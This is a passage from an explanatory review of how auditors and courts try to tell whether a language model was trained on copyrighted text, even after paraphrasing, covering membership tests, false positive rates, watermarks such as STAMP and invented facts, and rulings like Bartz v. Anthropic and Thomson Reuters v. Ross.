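Ahmed and colleagues deliberately made the measure strict. They couldn't see the training data, so they needed passages long enough that memorisation was by far the most plausible explanation. A paraphrase of a chapter isn't enough, because a model could write one after training on reviews and summaries. Verbatim extraction can therefore provide evidence against a developer's claim that the original wording was never in the training data, but it would normally miss a model trained only on rewritten text.

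Even when a model reproduces a book's text verbatim, it may not have learned that text from the book itself. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports a test of Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers deliberately left whole copyrighted books out of its training data. Phi 4 still reproduced some passages, and a manual check found that all of them came from text copied widely on the internet.

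### Scoring many rewrites at once

Ertan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could generate many paraphrases of an article and combine their membership scores, but they leave this to future work. Tao and Shokri (2024), in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, provide a formal basis for it. They test whether a model trained on anything within a given distance of a text, rather than on that exact text. An auditor samples texts from this range and combines their scores.

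One standard way to combine the samples' scores is to take the highest. This assumes that the training text is among the samples, which is almost impossible for a whole rewritten article. Another way is to average the scores, weighted by how likely each sample is. Tao and Shokri tested the approach on images, tables and text, and on images it beat ordinary tests with at most 15 samples per range. Their text variants differ from the original by only a few words, so the results don't show whether it works for deep rewrites.

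Averaging helps only if the errors in the scores differ between reconstructions. Suppose training raises the score of a typical reconstruction by 0.1, and scores vary by a standard deviation of 0.5 for other reasons. One reconstruction gives an AUC of about 0.56. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 reconstructions raises this to 0.76. But if half of the variance comes from the article itself, for instance because its subject is hard to predict, all 25 reconstructions share that part and the AUC reaches only 0.58. A good reference model would remove much of this shared error, so it might help more than additional reconstructions.

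An auditor could also score the article one sentence at a time and add up the scores, which is how the winner of Greiner-Petter and colleagues' 2026 competition searched for sources. A developer may keep only part of an article, and a score for the whole article mixes the sentences that were kept with those that were dropped. A sentence also has fewer plausible rewrites than an article, so some reconstructions would come closer to the hidden version. However, scores for short texts are noisy, and each sentence gives a membership test a much weaker signal than it gives a search engine.

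The winner's use of practice papers suggests a way to avoid tuning a method on the data it will be used to evaluate. An auditor could rewrite some unrelated texts, fine-tune an open model on the rewrites, use that model to choose the method and threshold, and then run the test once on the suspect model.

### Questions about facts and events

Questions can target an article's facts directly, unlike a membership score. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* tests whether a model can supply hard-to-guess words from a passage, and finds this more precise than DE-COP when both tests have only the passage. If the article was laundered before training, the wording around those words would no longer match what the model saw, so it might be better to ask in new words, such as "How many boats did the ice trap at Marren in 1854?"

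Suppose an article contains ten details that appear nowhere else, and a model that never trained on any version of it would guess each one correctly 5% of the time. The model's chance of getting four or more right would be about 0.1%. This assumes that the guesses are independent and that the details are unique, and uniqueness is hard to establish for a web page. Some rewrites also drop the details. Questions about general content are probably too easy or too imprecise, judging by how little training changed the scores in Ertan and colleagues' test.

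For fiction, an auditor could ask for a story and compare its events with the book's. *CopyBench* (2024) takes a list of events and characters from a published plot summary, gives a model the beginning of a story and counts how many of them appear in the continuation, excluding characters named in the prompt. An auditor could also check whether the events come in the same order, using the methods that compare citations. This test doesn't depend on wording, so it could work on a model trained on a rewritten novel. But a model could also learn the whole plot of *To Kill a Mockingbird* from a published summary, such as a study guide, without training on the novel or a rewrite of it.

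Auditors could also combine reconstruction with output comparison. In synthesis data reversion, the suspect model continues openings written in the suspected style, and Li and colleagues use its continuations only to refine the instruction. If the style is close to the developer's, the model might reproduce parts of any rewritten version it was trained on. Auditors could then measure how much the original article helps a separate, frozen model predict these continuations, as Guo and colleagues do with pairs of papers. They would also need continuations of the same openings from a model that never trained on the article, because almost any model will write about ice and boats when given an opening about an icy harbour.

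## What a positive result proves

Suppose a search of a training corpus finds a paragraph that looks like a rewrite of the Marren article, or a membership test gives the article a high score. To show that the developer broke the law, the article's owner would need to establish four claims, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | What it needs | What else could explain the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The texts are similar | A score well above that of independent texts on the same subject | Chance, standard vocabulary |
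| One text derives from the other | Dates, copied errors, or details that an independent writer would not share | Independent writing, a common source |
| The developer trained the model on the derived text | The text itself in the corpus, training records, or a model test with a known error rate | Training on other people's reviews, summaries or translations |
| The training was unlawful | Copying of protected expression without a licence or a legal exception | Use of facts alone, fair use, a licence |

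Plagiarism tools measure how similar two texts are and can help show whether one was derived from the other. A membership test checks only whether a model was trained on a text, so a high score is not evidence of who wrote that text.

### From similarity to derivation

Two historians who use the same harbour log will both report forty boats and eleven weeks of ice, even if neither copied the other. To rule out a common source, an auditor has to look for shared details that are in one historian's article but not in the log, such as a wrong figure or the historian's own comparison.

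A US court faced this problem in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, decided in February 2025. Ross had trained a legal search tool on about 25,000 question-and-answer memos. A contractor's lawyers had written the questions from headnotes, which are short summaries that Thomson Reuters' editors write of points in court opinions. A question that resembles a headnote may also resemble the opinion behind it, so Judge Stephanos Bibas compared the questions with both. He treated a closer resemblance to the headnote as strong evidence of copying, and he found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes.

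An auditor could do something similar with the description-length gain by giving a frozen model the harbour log in both scoring runs and the article in only one. Any remaining gain would come from what the article adds to the log.

Even a text clearly derived from the article may be a stranger's work, such as a student's summary or a translation on someone's blog. Membership tests may handle this case badly. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests on image classifiers often flag images that merely resemble a training image. In their hypothetical court case, the accused developer answers an auditor's test result by citing the test's error rate on such lookalikes. They conclude that the tests can recognise a group of similar examples that a model has memorised, but not which example in the group the developer used. If this also holds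 for text, the tolerance that lets a test detect a laundered version of the owner's article also lets it detect a stranger's summary.

Some researchers count a text as training data if the developer trained on any close neighbour of it. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, show that this does not make membership tests reliable. Someone can publish a text online that is not a close neighbour of a target text but still raises the target's score once a developer trains on it. In their example, a disgruntled author plants such a text to support a baseless lawsuit against an honest developer. In fine-tuning experiments, planted texts pushed the tests' accuracy well below chance. A court that relied on a membership score would therefore have to ask what else the text's owner had published.

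### How many flagged works the developer used

With reconstructed rewrites, Li and colleagues' test caught about 23% of laundered Wikipedia articles at a 5% false positive rate. If a publisher ran such a test on 1,000 works, the share of positives that were correct would depend heavily on how many of those works the developer had really used.

| Works used | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
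|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 | 49 | 9% |
| 200 | 46 | 40 | 53% |
| 500 | 115 | 25 | 82% |

A flag multiplies the odds that the developer used a work by 0.23/0.05, or 4.6, whatever the odds were before. If other evidence suggests that the developer used half of the publisher's works, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4.6:1. If the evidence suggests one in fifty, the developer probably still didn't use a flagged work. Reaching 95% confidence from there would take five independent positive tests of the same work, but tests of one work on one model are never independent.

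The total number of flags is more useful as evidence about the whole collection. If the developer used none of the works, the publisher should expect about 50 flags and will usually get between 36 and 64. If the developer used 20 works, the expected total is 54, which is still within that range. With 200 works used, it is 86, far above the range.

This comparison is valid only if the false positive rate for this publisher's works is actually 5%. If it were 9%, the test would flag about 90 of 1,000 unused works.

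### Why nobody knows the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* that an outsider cannot measure a test's false positive rate for a commercial model, which is how often the test would flag a work if the developer had left it out of the training data. Measuring it would require training the same model repeatedly without the work and counting the flags. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and even if they did, retraining a large model would cost too much.

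Auditors estimate the false positive rate by running the test on reference texts that the developer did not use, but this rate can differ from the chance of wrongly flagging the article in question. Suppose that models trained without the article have a loss of 0 on it half of the time, because of randomness in training, and a loss of 1 otherwise. Their loss on every reference text is 1. An auditor who flags any loss below 0.5 would find no false positives among the reference texts but would wrongly flag the article half of the time.

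The usual choices of reference text have problems of their own:

- Texts published after the model's training cutoff contain clues to their date, the flaw that inflated early test results.
- Texts published just after the cutoff are closer to those published just before it, but the comparison then covers only works from that narrow window. The stated cutoff may be wrong, and the developer may have collected the publisher's pages a year earlier.
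- Unpublished drafts of the same work are usually less polished than the final version, and nobody has quoted or discussed them.

Zhang, Das and colleagues isolate the last point by imagining that J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". An auditor then compares the model's loss on the published book with its loss on a copy in which the hero is called Leo Osborne. A developer who had removed every excerpt of the novels would still fail this test, because Wikipedia pages, reviews and fan writing all contain the name "Harry Potter". A model could also learn to summarise a book from such sources, though authors have offered this ability as evidence in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

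The false positive rate is harder to measure for a laundered novel, because this requires a model trained on every synopsis that strangers had written but not on the developer's own rewrite, and the synopses and the rewrite may be nearly the same kind of text.

The argument is convincing against anyone who offers a membership score as proof with a stated error rate. It is weaker against using the score as one piece of evidence among several, since US civil courts generally ask only which account is more likely. Chance variation in a training run is also a poor explanation when hundreds of an owner's works all have unusually low losses. But testing many works doesn't remove the other problems. If the works are all famous, for example, the web has reviews and summaries of each one, and these could lower the losses even if the model never trained on the works themselves.

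### A judge, a prosecutor and an accused developer

Ertan and colleagues model a copyright dispute in which the accused developer may have paraphrased the training data before training on it. A prosecutor submits a text and a membership score as evidence that the developer trained on the text. The judge cannot see the training data and decides by comparing the score with a threshold.

Their starting point is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the 1993 US Supreme Court decision that made reliability a condition for admitting scientific evidence. They take one part of reliability, robustness, and define it for a score A, a text x and any rewrite T(x) with the same meaning:

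|A(x) − A(T(x))| < ε

If the score for x is at least ε away from the threshold, every rewrite of x gets the same verdict. They define two texts as having the same meaning if a similarity measure rates the texts as close and training on one instead of the other doesn't noticeably change the model's usefulness. Because scores fell when they trained models on paraphrases, they conclude that membership tests alone are not enough for copyright auditing.

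This standard is close to impossible for likelihood scores to meet. A model trained on neither version will assign a higher likelihood to "The harbour at Marren froze" than to "Ice put Marren's anchorage out of use", because the score measures how predictable particular words are. A large enough ε would cover the difference, but then few scores would be far enough from the threshold to count.

A score that met the standard would depend only on meaning, so it would be as high for a stranger's faithful paraphrase as for the article itself. The judge would learn only that the model had picked up the content somewhere, which the developer might readily admit.

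Tests that fail the standard also mostly err by missing works that the developer used, because paraphrasing lowers those works' scores. Paraphrasing gives no obvious reason for an unused work to score high. Ertan and colleagues' objection to fixed thresholds is serious if the threshold comes from another model, but less so if the auditor sets a new one by testing reference texts on the suspect model itself. The auditor still has to find suitable reference texts, which is difficult for the reasons Zhang, Das and colleagues describe.

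The definition also applies to a single score for a single text, whereas an auditor can query the model with many reconstructions. A fairer test would cover the whole procedure, including the search for a rewrite. To pass, the procedure would have to give the same result however the developer rewrote the text, and flag unused works at a known rate. Li and colleagues' search would also fail this test, since its success varied greatly with the style of the rewrite.

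Parties to a lawsuit can sometimes examine the training data. In the lawsuit that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI gave the newspaper's experts access to training data on virtual machines in 2024. With such access, the dispute comes down to searching the corpus and comparing two texts.

### Marks placed in a text before release

Zhang, Das and colleagues' main remedy is for the owner to add something random before publishing. A news site might attach a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, the auditor computes the suspect model's loss on the true number and on the other possible numbers, and ranks them. If the developer never trained on the marked article, the true number is as likely to land in one place as in another. With N equally likely marks, the chance that it lands among the best k is at most:

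false positive rate ≤ k/N

If a test counts as positive when the true mark ranks among the top ten of 1,000 possible marks, its false positive rate is at most 1%. Calculating this bound doesn't require retraining a model or finding reference texts. The bound holds only if the owner chooses the mark at random and no other text on the web depends on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues therefore suggest hiding strings in a page's code, where only a crawler would read them. The copyright traps described earlier use a related idea.

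A developer who has a model rewrite the page would lose such a string, probably without even trying. Other marks sit in the wording itself. For Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, the mark is the choice among several paraphrases. A language model paraphrases each document several times, and each time a different secret key makes it slightly favour a different set of words. The owner publishes one version and keeps the rest. For each document, the auditor then computes:

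d = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions

Perplexity rises and falls with the loss. If the developer never saw the published versions, d should average about zero. A paired t-test shows whether the average is reliably negative.

Rastogi and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on another 6.7 billion tokens, in which each marked test question appeared once. Their test detected all four sets of questions, with p-values (the chance of a result at least this strong if the model had not trained on the questions) between 0.000007 and 0.0007. Ordinary membership tests on the same model did no better than guessing. Pooling many documents and comparing near-identical versions makes a faint signal detectable. However, in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) ran the same test with random keys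 on models that had not seen the data and found that its false positive rate could exceed the stated one.

In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) need only the model's replies. They paraphrase a dataset with SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that uses a key to influence each word choice, and look for the same influence in a fine-tuned model's replies. Their p-values go down to about 10⁻¹⁷², but these should not be taken literally. In 12 checks on models that had not trained on the marked data, six p-values were 0.98 or higher. A well-calibrated test would give a value that high about once in 50 checks. The scores evidently vary more than the formula assumes, so the very small p-values may be exaggerated too.

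Huang and colleagues get a firmer guarantee by making the key the only source of randomness. The key is 250 random pairs of common words, and they have a model edit the dataset so that the two words of each pair occur together more often. The auditor collects 20,000 replies from the suspect model and checks whether the secret pairs occur together more than the other possible pairs. If 2% of all pairs exceed some threshold, about five of the 250 secret pairs should exceed it by chance, and the probability that 12 or more do is about 0.5%. This holds for any model and any training data, as long as the model has no connection to the key.

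They detected the mark in 58 of 60 fine-tuning runs at a 5% threshold, compared with 36 for TRACE. The mark was still detectable, with a p-value below 0.01, in eight of nine tests that applied random deletions, synonym swaps or added emoji at rates of 20% or 30%. They make no claim about deliberate rewriting, and they cite earlier work showing that no watermark can survive arbitrary rewriting. Adding the mark also changes much of the wording. The edited questions kept only 28% to 41% of the original three-word runs, which a benchmark designer may accept but a novelist would not.

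### Whether marks survive rewriting

Most evidence on full rewriting comes from watermarked texts rather than from models trained on them. *SAMark* (2026) tested detection after three kinds of document-level rewriting, at a 1% false positive rate. Detectors still recognised 29% to 78% of texts with the type of watermark that STAMP uses, 25% to 44% of those with SynthID, and 77% to 84% of those with a newer watermark designed to withstand paraphrase. A model absorbs only a trace of the pattern left in its training text, so detection through the model would be much harder.

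*Overview of PAN 2026* describes a new task in which programs hide a mark in an existing text, the organisers alter the text in undisclosed ways, and the programs then look for the mark. This task, too, measures only whether the mark survives in the text, not in a model trained on it.

*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.864 for detecting planted marks after complete paraphrasing. Weinberg simulated the scores instead of training models, drawing them from a bell curve and raising the average for marked texts by amounts derived from earlier studies. The result follows from those assumptions and is not evidence that real marks survive paraphrasing.

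The most relevant experiment uses invented facts as watermarks. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) made up an Argentine dessert called Heritage Pie, containing pheasant, okra and papaya. They added documents about it to the training data of small models, then compared the loss on the combination in the documents with the loss on 1,000 random alternatives, such as a Heritage Pie from France with turkey. The models learned the invented facts even when every document described them in different words and a different style. The signal was weaker than with identical copies, but the gap narrowed as the number of documents grew. An auditor can also check for the watermark by asking the model where Heritage Pie comes from.

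This comes close to testing laundering, since a rewritten document would state the same fact in new words. However, the researchers varied the wording themselves, and a developer's rewriting model might drop the fact altogether. The researchers trained models of at most one billion parameters from scratch, although the invented facts also survived later fine-tuning in an existing model with seven billion. In the main experiments, with 100 million tokens of training data, the signal was significant at every document length only with 256 or more documents, and it weakened as the researchers added other data. A newspaper could hardly use this method if it had to publish hundreds of false reports.

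Invented facts may also fail the condition that no other text depends on the mark. Hidden random strings meet it because nobody reads them, but a rewriter discards them for the same reason. Readers can repeat a fact that survives rewriting, so if a food blogger copies the recipe, a model may learn about Heritage Pie without its developer using the owner's page. The mark would still show that the information originated with the owner, which an ordinary fact cannot show.

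### What courts have decided

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts or ideas. Anyone may write that ice trapped forty boats at Marren in 1854, and an arithmetic exercise about those boats probably copies no protected expression. A translation or close paraphrase usually does, because an author's rights extend to adaptations. Drastic rewriting thus makes training harder to detect and weakens the legal claim against the rewritten text.

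Fiction gets more protection, since its characters and events are inventions. In October 2025, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a claim by novelists that ChatGPT's summaries of their books infringed copyright. The judge held that a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* could be similar enough to the novel to infringe, because it repeated so much of the plot, characters and themes. The ruling left open whether fair use, the US exception for some unlicensed uses, would excuse the summary.

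A developer who launders a text must copy the original to rewrite it, and a court can examine that copy separately. This mattered in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Ertan and colleagues note that the June 2025 decision found training on the authors' books lawful, and that it relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. They don't mention that the ruling also held that fair use did not cover keeping a library of millions of pirated books. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Records of what the company had downloaded decided the matter, so a membership test would have added nothing.

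Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another California judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Testing of the model helped Meta in this case, because experts could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books.

The Ross case is the closest to laundering. The contractor's lawyers had instructions not to simply paste headnotes into their questions, and the tool's users never saw the headnotes. Judge Bibas still rejected fair use, largely because Ross was building a competitor to Thomson Reuters' service. It is uncertain how far the ruling applies to language models, because Ross's tool was a search engine that did not generate text, and the company appealed. The ruling does show that a court can find infringement in rewritten training data when it can compare both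 texts.

Courts also disagree about whether a model itself contains a copy. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. It held that the model contained the lyrics, and that they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The reasoning about coincidence is essentially the argument for using verbatim extraction as evidence. A week earlier, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model that does not store the pictures it learned from is not an infringing copy.

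### What developers must disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, providers list the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, generally the top 10% by amount of content. They also describe any synthetic data and the models that generated it. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a higher-level description of the training datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material and whether the developer used synthetic data.

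Neither law requires developers to list individual works or record which page each synthetic text came from. An owner might learn that a developer scraped their site heavily and also trained on synthetic text. Laundering could have happened in those circumstances, but they are also ordinary practice. Such a disclosure can still change how likely a test result is to be correct. If it raised the estimated share of a publisher's works that the developer had used from one in fifty to one in two, the probability that a flag from the test above is correct would rise from 9% to 82%.
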